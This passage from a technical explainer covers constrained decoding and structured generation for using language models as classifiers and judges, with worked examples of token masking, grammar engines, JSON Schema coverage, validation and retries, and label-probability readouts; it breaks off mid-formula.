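# Constrained decoding and structured generation: using language models as classifiers and judges

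## Classifiers, judges and how a language model produces text

In constrained decoding, software controls what a language model writes by blocking, at each step, every continuation that would break a stated rule. The rule may describe a whole data format, such as JSON, a text format that programs commonly use to exchange information, or it may just list two permitted words. Structured generation is a broader term for producing output in a fixed format by any method, including asking the model for the format and checking the reply afterwards.

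A language model can make decisions when its output is restricted to a short list of permitted words. It can route a customer's message to the right department, or judge whether another model's answer is correct. The second use is called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). Developers use it to compare models and to monitor them in service, where, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, human annotation at the same scale would be too slow and expensive.

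### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. An autoregressive language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary given all the tokens before it, $P(x_n \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{n-1})$. *Out of One, Many* (2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one. If "come" is changed to "eat", the order reverses.

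The network arrives at these probabilities in two stages. It first gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentiation makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

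Suppose a judge reads a passage and an answer, and returns "supported" if the passage backs the answer and "unsupported" if it does not. The passage is "The library opened in 1931 and moved to Mill Street in 1974", and the answer is "The library has stood on Mill Street since 1931". When the verdict is due, only three tokens have any real chance: "unsupported" with a logit of 4, "supported" with 3, and "The" with 2. The softmax converts these logits to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. (An actual model may split "unsupported" into two tokens, which adds complications.)

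The software then has to choose a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so this judge would return "unsupported" on every run. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in four would return "supported" for the same passage and answer. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities by dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "unsupported" from 0.67 to 0.87, while temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

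### Why free text is hard for a program to use

About one sampled run in eleven would begin with "The" and could continue as "The answer seems mostly supported". A person would read that as a hedged yes, but a program that has to choose an action, such as publishing the answer or holding it back, has no rule for interpreting "mostly". Searching for "supported" doesn't help, because "unsupported" and "not supported by the passage" also contain it.

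Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, had the same problem when they tested eleven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on sorting texts into categories. Their program looks for the longest label first because one of the label sets contains both "positive" and "very positive". Some replies were formatted as bullet points, began with "Answer:", or had formatting marks around the label. If the program cannot parse a reply, it marks the answer wrong.

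Outright failures of this kind have become rare. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recorded wrongly formatted verdicts in 1.2% to 3.8% of cases for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, and in none for GPT-4. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, Cook and Song measured an error rate of 0.22% for the smallest model they tried and 0.01% for the one with 31 billion parameters. At the lower rate, a service that needs a million verdicts a day would still get about a hundred broken ones, but a small experiment would not need to be redesigned.

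The vagueness is a deeper problem than the formatting. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Key Problem of evaluation: the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing are language models, the same systems being tested. One solution is to fix the set of possible answers in advance, as multiple-choice questions and constrained output do, so that replies can be checked by comparing strings. However, the label set must then contain an adequate answer. If the correct answer is "partly supported" and the list has only two other labels, the judge will still return one of them.

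### Classifiers and judges

A classifier is a procedure that assigns an input one label from a finite set. A spam filter, for example, is a classifier with two labels. Most classifiers also return a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 meant to express how likely the label is to be right. A language model becomes a classifier when its prompt describes the labels and something ensures that the reply is one of them. It needs no training examples for the task, and the label set can be large. Cook and Song's tests use sets of 3 to 151 labels.

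A judge is a language model that evaluates a text, usually the output of another model, and its verdict is the label or grade it returns. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) writes the operation as $R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$, where $J$ is the judge, the $C_i$ are the candidate texts and $R$ is the result. The judgment is pointwise with one candidate, pairwise with two and listwise with more. The result may be a score, a ranking or a selection of the best candidates. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) also allows the result to be a plain sentence.

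When $R$ comes from a finite list, the judge is a classifier whose input contains something a model wrote. A pairwise judge that can declare a tie has three labels, and a judge that grades in whole numbers from 1 to 10 has ten ordered labels. The judge in the library example has two labels.

A judge that writes a paragraph of criticism can form a classifier when combined with a few lines of ordinary code. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026) describes a judge that compares a specification with the source code and returns a list of findings, each with a category, a severity and, where one applies, a quotation. Code then validates the findings and labels the record as having an issue if at least one valid finding remains, and as having none otherwise. The code treats a reply that departs from the schema (the formal description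 of the fields and their permitted values) as invalid and does not try to repair it.

The equivalence matters because statisticians have long had tools for imperfect classifiers, and these also apply to judges. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, most pipelines instead take the verdicts as ground truth or apply rough corrections. Verdicts on quality are harder to score than spam filtering, though, because the reference is often another person's opinion, and people disagree. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases, the same level at which humans agreed with one another. A judge on such a task cannot be expected to reach 100%, since some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people rather than the judge's errors.

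### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference. It can be high even for a useless judge when one label is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 answers are supported, a judge that always returns "supported" has an accuracy of 0.90 but finds none of the unsupported answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore describes a two-label judge by its sensitivity and specificity. In the library setting, sensitivity is the share of truly supported answers that the judge marks "supported", and specificity is the share of truly unsupported answers that it marks "unsupported". The judge that always returns "supported" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

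The remaining measures concern the judge's confidence in each verdict. For case $i$, let $c_i$ be that confidence, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Discrimination is how well the confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simpler reading than its name. Pick one right verdict and one wrong verdict at random: AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. (In many other fields AUROC measures how well a score separates two classes of input. Here the two classes are the judge's own successes and failures.)

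Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, give the standard condition, $\mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p$. Applied to a judge, it means that among all verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts the $n$ verdicts into bins $B_\ell$ by confidence, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

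$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{\ell} \frac{|B_\ell|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_\ell) - \mathrm{conf}(B_\ell) \right|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

It responds to both properties at once. Lower is better for ECE and for the Brier score.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse, but a small example shows the difference. Suppose three judges give identical verdicts, 70% of them right, and differ only in the confidence they assign to those verdicts.

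| Confidence attached | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.65 when right, 0.55 when wrong | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With a constant confidence of 0.9, all verdicts fall into one bin, and the gap there is 0.9 minus 0.7, or 0.2. Every pair of verdicts is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Lowering the constant to 0.7 removes the calibration error but adds no information about which verdicts to trust. Mbacke and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that always outputs the overall frequency of the positive class, which is perfectly calibrated even though it ignores its input. The third judge is badly calibrated, but a threshold at 0.6 would catch all its mistakes.

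Ranking matters more than calibration for escalation, which means passing doubtful cases to a stronger model or a person. Calibration matters more when a program multiplies the probability by a measure of how much harm an error would do. Rescaling can often fix poor calibration afterwards, but it can't rank cases that were all given the same probability.

The case in the first row occurs in practice. When a model returns a bare label with no confidence, Cook and Song treat the confidence as 100%. Averaged over nine of their models and five datasets, these plain-text labels had an accuracy of 0.724, an AUROC of 0.500 and an ECE of 0.276, which equals the error rate. The Brier score is also 0.276, because each wrong verdict contributes 1 and each right one contributes 0.

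### Origins

An early version of the method, described in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), put fill-in-the-blank questions to masked language models, which predict a missing word from the text on both sides of it. To test whether two sentences contradict each other, Schick and Schütze joined the sentences into a line such as "Mia likes pie? ___, Mia hates pie" and compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" in the gap. A mapping they called a verbalizer assigned one word to each label, and a softmax over the scores of those words alone gave the label probabilities. They fine-tuned models on such questions, used them to label more examples, and trained an ordinary classifier on the result. With ten labelled examples, this procedure sorted news articles into four categories with 87.5% accuracy, while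 conventional training on the same ten reached 25.0%, no better than guessing.

Later in 2020, OpenAI applied the idea to an autoregressive model, GPT-3, without any task-specific training. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes placing each possible answer after the question, computing how likely the model is to continue with it, and choosing the most likely one. For tasks with two possible answers, the labels were words such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, so that they carried some meaning. As *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices* (2023) explains, a model guided only by a prompt may write something that is not among the options, and scoring the options avoids this problem. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) still ranks answers by likelihood for open-weight models, but uses generated text for closed ones because their logits are unavailable.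 *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) distinguishes between scoring the full text of each answer and listing the answers in the prompt and scoring only their letters.

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues published their study of GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers. Their prompts asked for a short explanation followed by a verdict in a strict format, either a letter for the better answer or a tie, or a rating from 1 to 10. Only the prompt kept the model to that format. In July, *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) presented the method behind Outlines, an open-source library that enforces a pattern or grammar by blocking tokens. Earlier software could also do this, but the Guidance library, which the paper used for comparison, had to go through all 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary at every step. Outlines builds an index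 in advance, so the check takes little computation. In September 2026, the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns probabilities over options supplied by the caller and writes no text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces Jev's interface to label-word classification, likelihood scoring, constrained decoding and earlier judges.

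## How an output constraint is enforced token by token

Constrained decoding leaves the model unchanged. The network computes its logits as usual, and separate software, the grammar engine, edits them before the sampler picks a token. The developer states the constraint as a list of labels, a text pattern or a JSON schema. The engine compiles it into a structure that tracks what the model has written and what may follow.

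### The masking loop

For each token, the software goes through the same steps:

1. The model computes its logits.
2. The engine finds the permitted tokens, meaning those after which a valid output is still possible.
3. It sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity.
4. The softmax and the sampler then work as usual.
5. The engine advances its state by the characters of that token, and the loop repeats until the model produces the end token.

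Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, define the second step exactly. Let $L$ be the set of complete outputs that the rule allows, $u$ the text written so far and $\tau(v)$ the characters of token $v$. The permitted set is

$$A(u) = \{\, v : u\,\tau(v) \text{ is the beginning of some string in } L \,\}$$

and the end token belongs to it only when $u$ is itself in $L$. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, blocked tokens get a probability of zero. A permitted token gets

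$$q(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w \in A(u)} e^{z_w}}$$

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) note in *XGrammar* that masking preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step. The relative probabilities of whole outputs can still change, because the mask doesn't account for how likely the model is to complete each partial output validly.

The structure the engine builds depends on the rule. For a list of labels, a trie is enough, which is a tree of token sequences where labels that start with the same tokens share a branch. For example, "very positive" and "very negative" separate only after "very". At each step, the permitted tokens are those on the branches leaving the current node.

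A regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, becomes a finite-state machine. The machine has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and transitions that determine the next state for a given character. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state. A token is permitted if its characters lead from the current state to a live state. Willard and Louf illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask blocks only "A". If the model writes ".2", the number has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain permitted. If it writes "1" instead, every token except "A" remains permitted.

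JSON needs more than this, because objects can be nested to any depth and a finite set of states cannot track how many brackets are open. Engines therefore describe JSON with a context-free grammar, a set of rules that may refer to one another and to themselves. They match text against the grammar with a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to the finite states. The automaton puts a return address on the stack when it enters a nested object and removes it when the object ends, so it can reject `{"a":1]`, where the closing bracket is the wrong kind.

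### A verdict worked by hand

Suppose the judge from the library example must return either `{"verdict":"supported"}` or `{"verdict":"unsupported"}`, without spaces. At the first step, "The" has a logit of 3, `{"` has 2 and `{` has 0. Without a mask, "The" would have a probability of 0.71. The mask removes it and leaves 0.88 for `{"` and 0.12 for `{`. With greedy decoding, the remaining steps are as follows.

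| Text so far | Permitted tokens | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"`, `{` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `verdict`, `ver`, `v` | `verdict` |
| `{"verdict` | `":"`, `":`, `"` | `":"` |
| `{"verdict":"` | `un`, `supported`, `u`, `s` | `un` |
| `{"verdict":"un` | `supported`, `s` | `supported` |
| `{"verdict":"unsupported` | `"}`, `"` | `"}` |
| `{"verdict":"unsupported"}` | the end token | the end token |

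The model's probabilities affect the result only in the fourth row. Suppose that `partly` has a logit of 5 in that row, `un` has 4 and `supported` has 3, and that the single letters are too unlikely to matter. The probabilities before masking are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After masking, `un` has 0.73 and `supported` has 0.27, so the judge returns "unsupported". The finished JSON doesn't show that `partly` had the highest logit.

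### Where characters and tokens do not line up

Several rows list more than one permitted token although only one text is possible. The rule applies to characters, but the model writes tokens, and the same characters can be split into tokens in many ways. In an example from the Guidance project's *Making Structured Outputs Go Brrr* (2025), the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models splits the 39 bytes of `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}` into 12 tokens. One of them, `","`, closes a value, separates two fields and opens the next name.

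*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* calls tokens of this kind bridge tokens, because they span several elements of the grammar. An engine that only permits tokens inside a single element would make the model write the quotation mark, the comma and the next quotation mark separately. The text would be the same, but this split is rare in training data, which almost always uses the tokenizer's standard split. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* found that such naive masks force tokens the model would probably not have chosen. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey, calls the ideal constraint minimally invasive, meaning that it still allows every valid output the model could have written without it. XGrammar and llguidance, two of the main engines, get closer to this ideal by checking tokens byte by byte, which lets bridge tokens through.

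A similar problem arises where a fixed template meets generated text. In the Guidance example, the token before the text value is `":"`, while the token before the number 42 is `":` without the second quotation mark. A template that stops at `{"verdict":` therefore resembles text that continues with a number, even though a word must follow. Token healing fixes this by removing the template's last token and letting the model generate it again, provided the new token begins with the removed characters.

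Most tokens in the table's verdict are the only valid option at their position. The software can append such tokens without running the model, which can save more time than enforcing the constraint takes. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token for an unconstrained Llama model on schemas for function calls. The Guidance library, which skips the model run for these tokens, took 6.4 milliseconds. Outlines and the grammar module of llama.cpp, which did not, took about 30.

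Skipping is hard because forced characters do not always determine the tokens. After `{"`, the characters `verdict":"` are certain, but the last quotation mark could belong to a token that also contains the first letters of the value. A comment in the code of vLLM, a widely used program for serving open-weight models, lists skipping as future work. According to the comment, computing the forced bytes should always work, but computing the forced tokens works only with canonical tokenizers.

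### The main engines

Finding the permitted tokens is the slow step, because the vocabulary may have 128,000 entries and the engine must repeat the check for every output token. The engine can run on the CPU while the GPU computes the logits, so a mask adds almost no delay if it is ready in time. According to the Guidance project, the engine has between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds to compute each mask, depending on the model and on how many requests the server handles at once. Engines differ mainly in how much of the work they do in advance.

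Outlines does nearly all the work of finding permitted tokens before generation starts. It runs every token through the finite-state machine from every state that could read it, and stores the permitted tokens for each state in an index. Building the index delays the start of generation. Geng and colleagues measured median compilation times of 3.5 seconds for function-call schemas and 8 seconds for medium-sized schemas from GitHub.

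XGrammar cannot check every token against every possible stack in advance, because a stack can have any depth. Dong and colleagues observed that the top of the stack is usually enough to determine whether a token is valid. The exceptions are tokens that finish the current rule and continue into the rule that called it. XGrammar checks these during generation and all other tokens in advance. For Llama 3.1 and a general JSON grammar, 1,134 of 128,000 tokens were exceptions, and a further analysis of what can follow each rule reduced them to 120.

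The third engine, llguidance, is a redesign of the core of Guidance and computes almost nothing in advance. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree, in which tokens with the same first bytes share a branch, and uses a parser to search it. If the rule requires a digit, the parser rejects "a" and skips "an", "and" and "ant". The Guidance project reports an average of about 50 microseconds per mask and a start-up time of 2 milliseconds. Moskal's *llguidance-1.7.5 metadata and description* reports that fewer than 1% of masks took longer than a millisecond.

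Newer engines also handle outputs that are only partly constrained. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it produces a tag, such as the opening of a tool call. The engine enforces that tool's schema, then returns to free text. It builds masks only for states the output reaches and reuses parts that different schemas share, which reduced compilation time from more than 1,000 milliseconds in XGrammar to about 10.

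The speed comparisons between engines conflict. Li and colleagues measured llguidance at 250 to more than 1,000 microseconds per token on tool calls, while the Guidance project reports that XGrammar's preparation often takes seconds and sometimes minutes. Each team chose its own workload. Speed can also depend on how a developer writes the grammar. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same strings always give the same masks, but that the work per token can stay constant with one and grow with the square of the length with the other. These differences matter little for an output as small as a two-label verdict.

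Hosted services run the engine on their own servers. OpenAI added Structured Outputs to its API in August 2024 so that callers could send a JSON schema with a request. By May 2025, it had switched the feature to llguidance. Google offers a similar mode for Gemini. The caller receives finished text and does not need the logits. But reading label probabilities requires access to token probabilities, which a schema mode does not provide by itself.

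### How much of JSON Schema the engines cover

JSON Schema, the standard language for such schemas, can express much more than a list of permitted values. It can limit a number to a range, make one field depend on another, or require all elements of a list to be different. To enforce that last rule, the engine must remember every earlier element, according to the JSON Schema project's case study of .txt, the company that develops Outlines. Most products therefore support only part of JSON Schema or validate the output afterwards.

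Geng and colleagues measured the gap on schemas collected from GitHub, configuration files and service interfaces. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted and for how many it produced valid output. The open engines all ran with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, while OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model.

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | Hard GitHub schemas: valid |
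|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI rejected most difficult schemas up front but produced valid output for nearly all those it accepted. Outlines accepted many difficult schemas but then failed to finish within the 40-second limit. These figures date from early 2025, before OpenAI changed engines. Moskal is an author of both this benchmark and llguidance.

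An engine can also accept a schema and enforce it wrongly. Geng and colleagues call an engine over-constrained if it blocks valid outputs and under-constrained if it allows invalid ones. On an official test suite covering 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar failed to compile schemas in 3 categories but was under-constrained in 38. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 categories and was under-constrained in 1. A program that relies on the result can handle an error message at the start more easily than a rule that the engine fails to enforce without warning.

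### Validating and retrying

A developer can also skip masking and instead ask for the format in the prompt, check the reply with an ordinary validator, and retry if it fails. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick compared the two approaches in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, using the 9,558 schemas in Geng and colleagues' benchmark. Popular constrained decoders produced valid output for as few as 50% of the schemas. Validation with feedback, which returns the error messages to the model before the next attempt, reached 95% and typically took one to three seconds longer per schema.

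With OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, the hosted schema mode covered 50.2% of schemas in an average of 1.7 seconds. Free generation produced valid output for 86% of schemas at the first attempt and for 94% after up to five retries with error messages as feedback, in 3.6 seconds. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the schema mode covered 77.9% and retrying with feedback covered 98%. Retrying without the error messages did almost as well on simple schemas, but feedback added 5 to 6 percentage points on schemas with more than 500 fields.

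Free generation beats a method that promises valid output partly because the measure counts a schema as a failure if the service cannot handle it, even if the model would have done well without the service. The result also depends on the strength of the model. Without a constraint, the small Llama model in the earlier study produced valid output for 13% of the hard GitHub schemas, whereas GPT-5 nano reached 91.7% on that group by starting again after each failure.

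These results are weak evidence against masking for judges. GPT-5 nano's schema mode covered 97.0% of the function-call schemas, compared with 98.8% for retrying. A judge may need only a single field with two permitted values, which is simpler than most of those schemas. Lee and colleagues note that their average counts every schema equally, while actual use may be concentrated on easier or harder ones. They still see a role for masking where latency is critical or only one attempt is possible.

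The two methods also combine well. The engine enforces what it can, and a validator checks the rest. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) applied the first step in a test of JSON generation. Its software could not convert five of the schemas into grammars, so it enforced only general JSON syntax for those five. Across the whole test, grammars made from the schemas did better than JSON syntax alone, which did better than no constraint.

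### What a completed output guarantees

Alpay and Senturk prove that every output that ends with the end token belongs to $L$, the set of outputs the rule allows. The proof assumes that the engine computes the permitted tokens correctly, so it does not cover schema rules the engine ignores.

The mask ensures only that the text so far could be completed, not that it will be. Services limit the number of tokens in a reply, and generation stops at the limit even if the output is unfinished. A verdict cut off at `{"verdict":"un` will fail to parse, which at least reveals the problem. A bare grade is more dangerous because it can still look valid when cut off. If the tokenizer splits "10" into two digits and the limit falls between them, the program receives 1. Checking why generation stopped catches both cases.

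Enforcing an output's form does not ensure that its content is correct. In the library example, both verdicts have the right form, but one is wrong. *STAGE* (2026) measured both form and accuracy on a task in which models turn source texts into JSON. For a four-billion-parameter model not trained on the task, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs but not the accuracy of the values. Training on the task raised value accuracy by 22 percentage points. Adding the grammar to the trained model then lowered schema validity by four points, which *STAGE* attributes to the grammar removing tokens that the model would have written correctly. Since a correct engine cannot make a finished output invalid, the loss suggests that the grammar did not match the schema or that some outputs never finished.

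*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the same prompt and preceding reasoning, masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the constraint permits that answer. For this result to apply to a judge, the label set must include the correct label.

A mask that allows only two labels can hide a refusal. A model asked to evaluate a harmful text might begin with "Sorry", but the mask blocks that word, and the program receives a verdict that looks like any other. The Guidance project shows a grammar that avoids this by letting a model asked for an address finish its reasoning and then write either the address or a sentence that begins "Sorry, I can't help you". A judge can have a third label, such as "cannot judge", so that the program can count refusals separately.

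### Descriptions written inside a schema

A schema can also describe each field in ordinary language, for example by explaining what "supported" means. The engine does not enforce these descriptions. They can influence the verdict only if they are in the model's input, and their effect then depends on how closely the model follows them.

Lin (2026) tested this in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* by having models sort 48 short workplace messages into four kinds of argument. The labels were invented words such as "tomil" and "varek", so a model could not guess their meaning. Lin put the same definitions either in the schema or in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). In a third condition, the system prompt was correct but the schema assigned each definition to the wrong label. The table gives the accuracy of models with reasoning switched off, averaged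 over five runs.

| Model | Definitions in schema | Definitions in system prompt | Correct prompt, wrong schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8% | 52.5% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9% | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |

All six models used the descriptions, since most configurations scored close to chance (25%) without any definitions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 gave the descriptions less weight than the system prompt and were barely affected by wrong descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell far below chance in the third condition, so it mostly followed the schema rather than the prompt. The placement of the definitions had seemed to make little difference to GPT-5.5, but its score fell 27 points when the schema and the prompt conflicted.

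The test is small, so each message changes the result of a single run by about two percentage points, and a schema with every definition swapped is an extreme case. Lin's additional experiments with several fields showed no reliable effect of placement in either direction. In practice, a developer is more likely to revise a label's definition in the prompt and forget the older copy in the schema. Lin recommends keeping a single source for the definitions and testing each model with a deliberate conflict, which takes fewer than 100 calls.

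## Reading label probabilities from a language model

A verdict such as `{"verdict":"unsupported"}` doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or almost chose the other label. The model already computes this information in each pass, as a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A readout is a rule that turns these token probabilities into label probabilities. The most probable label is then the verdict, and its probability is the confidence.

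### Labels of one token

If every label is a single token, one pass over the prompt is enough. Let $t_y$ be the token for label $y$, and $p(t_y \mid x)$ its probability right after the prompt $x$. The restricted softmax divides each label's probability by the sum over all labels:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(t_y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} p(t_{y'} \mid x)}$$

In the library example, "unsupported" had a probability of about 0.67 and "supported" about 0.24. The readout divides each by their sum, 0.91, which gives 0.73 and 0.27 when computed from the unrounded values. The sum is the legal mass, the share of the model's original probability that falls on permitted tokens.

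*System1-Arena* (2026) gives an open model a typical prompt: an instruction to reply only with a label, then a question about which date falls 80 days after 18 March 1968, with four dates marked A to D. The prompt ends where the reply would begin, and the software reads the log-probabilities of the four letters at that position without the model generating any text. For yes-or-no questions, the software adds the probability of "Yes" to that of "yes", and the probability of "No" to that of "no".

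The capitalised forms matter because the vocabulary has separate tokens for them, and often for versions with a leading space. A readout that looks at only one form misses part of the label's probability. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, therefore sum over the sets $V_{\text{yes}}$ and $V_{\text{no}}$ of all tokens that express each verdict:

$$\hat{p}(\text{yes} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_{\text{yes}}} p(v \mid x)}{\sum_{v \in V_{\text{yes}}} p(v \mid x) + \sum_{v \in V_{\text{no}}} p(v \mid x)}$$

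*alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a contest entry on detecting false statements about images, pools five forms of "True" in this way and does the same with five forms of "False".

Hosted services may return only part of the distribution. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey Response Generation* that OpenAI's API returns only the 20 most probable tokens, so a label outside that list has no reported probability. They also tested a version that first restricts the vocabulary to the labels, which guarantees a probability for each one.

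The software must also read probabilities at the right position. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a two-billion-parameter model answer questions in a fixed format, with one field for a short answer and another for a more detailed one. They used the average log-probability of the generated tokens as a confidence score. The score's AUROC was 0.80 when computed over the short answer alone, but 0.64 when computed over the whole output, including the format's punctuation.

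### Labels of several tokens

The first token of a longer label may not identify it. SST-5, a dataset of film reviews, has the labels "very negative", "negative", "neutral", "positive" and "very positive". Suppose a model gives the following probabilities for one review. The numbers are invented and leave out the token that ends the answer.

| Position | "positive" | "negative" | "neutral" | "very" |
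|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| After "very" | 0.80 | 0.10 | not permitted | not permitted |

The remaining probability, 0.30 at the first position and at most 0.10 at the second, goes to tokens that don't lead to any label.

The simplest readout multiplies the probabilities along each label. Software adds logarithms instead, because products of many small numbers become too small to store accurately. For a label with tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, the total log-likelihood is

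$$s_{\mathrm{TL}}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

and a softmax over the scores gives the label probabilities:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(y')}}$$

"Very positive" gets 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so "positive" has the highest score, 0.30. The five products add up to 0.675, and dividing 0.30 by this sum gives "positive" a confidence of 0.44.

Length-normalised likelihood divides the score by the number of tokens:

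$$s_{\mathrm{LN}}(y) = \frac{s_{\mathrm{TL}}(y)}{n}$$

This is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. "Positive" has only one token and stays at 0.30, but "very positive" rises to $\sqrt{0.20}$, or about 0.45, and becomes the verdict, even though the model and the review haven't changed.

Google's work on machine translation uses a milder correction, which divides the total by $\left(\frac{5+n}{6}\right)^{\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Cook and Song set $\alpha$ to 0.6. For a label of two tokens, the divisor is then about 1.10 instead of 2, so "positive" still ranks first.

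The probability tree works through the trie of labels instead. At each node, it divides the probability of each permitted token by the sum over all permitted tokens there, and then multiplies the results along the path:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})}{\sum_{c \in C_i} p(c \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})}$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of permitted tokens at step $i$. For "very positive", this gives (0.25 / 0.70) × (0.8 / 0.9) = 0.32. The tree renormalises at every step, while the total log-likelihood renormalises once, over complete labels. The four readouts give these probabilities for the same review:

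| Readout | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Very positive | Very negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total likelihood | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Length-normalised | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Google's length correction | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Probability tree | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Cook and Song propose a further variant that scores only the tokens where labels diverge. If $D(y)$ is the set of those positions on the path to label $y$, and $m$ is their number, the scores become

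$$s^{D}_{\mathrm{TL}}(y) = \sum_{i \in D(y)} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}), \qquad s^{D}_{\mathrm{LN}}(y) = \frac{s^{D}_{\mathrm{TL}}(y)}{m}$$

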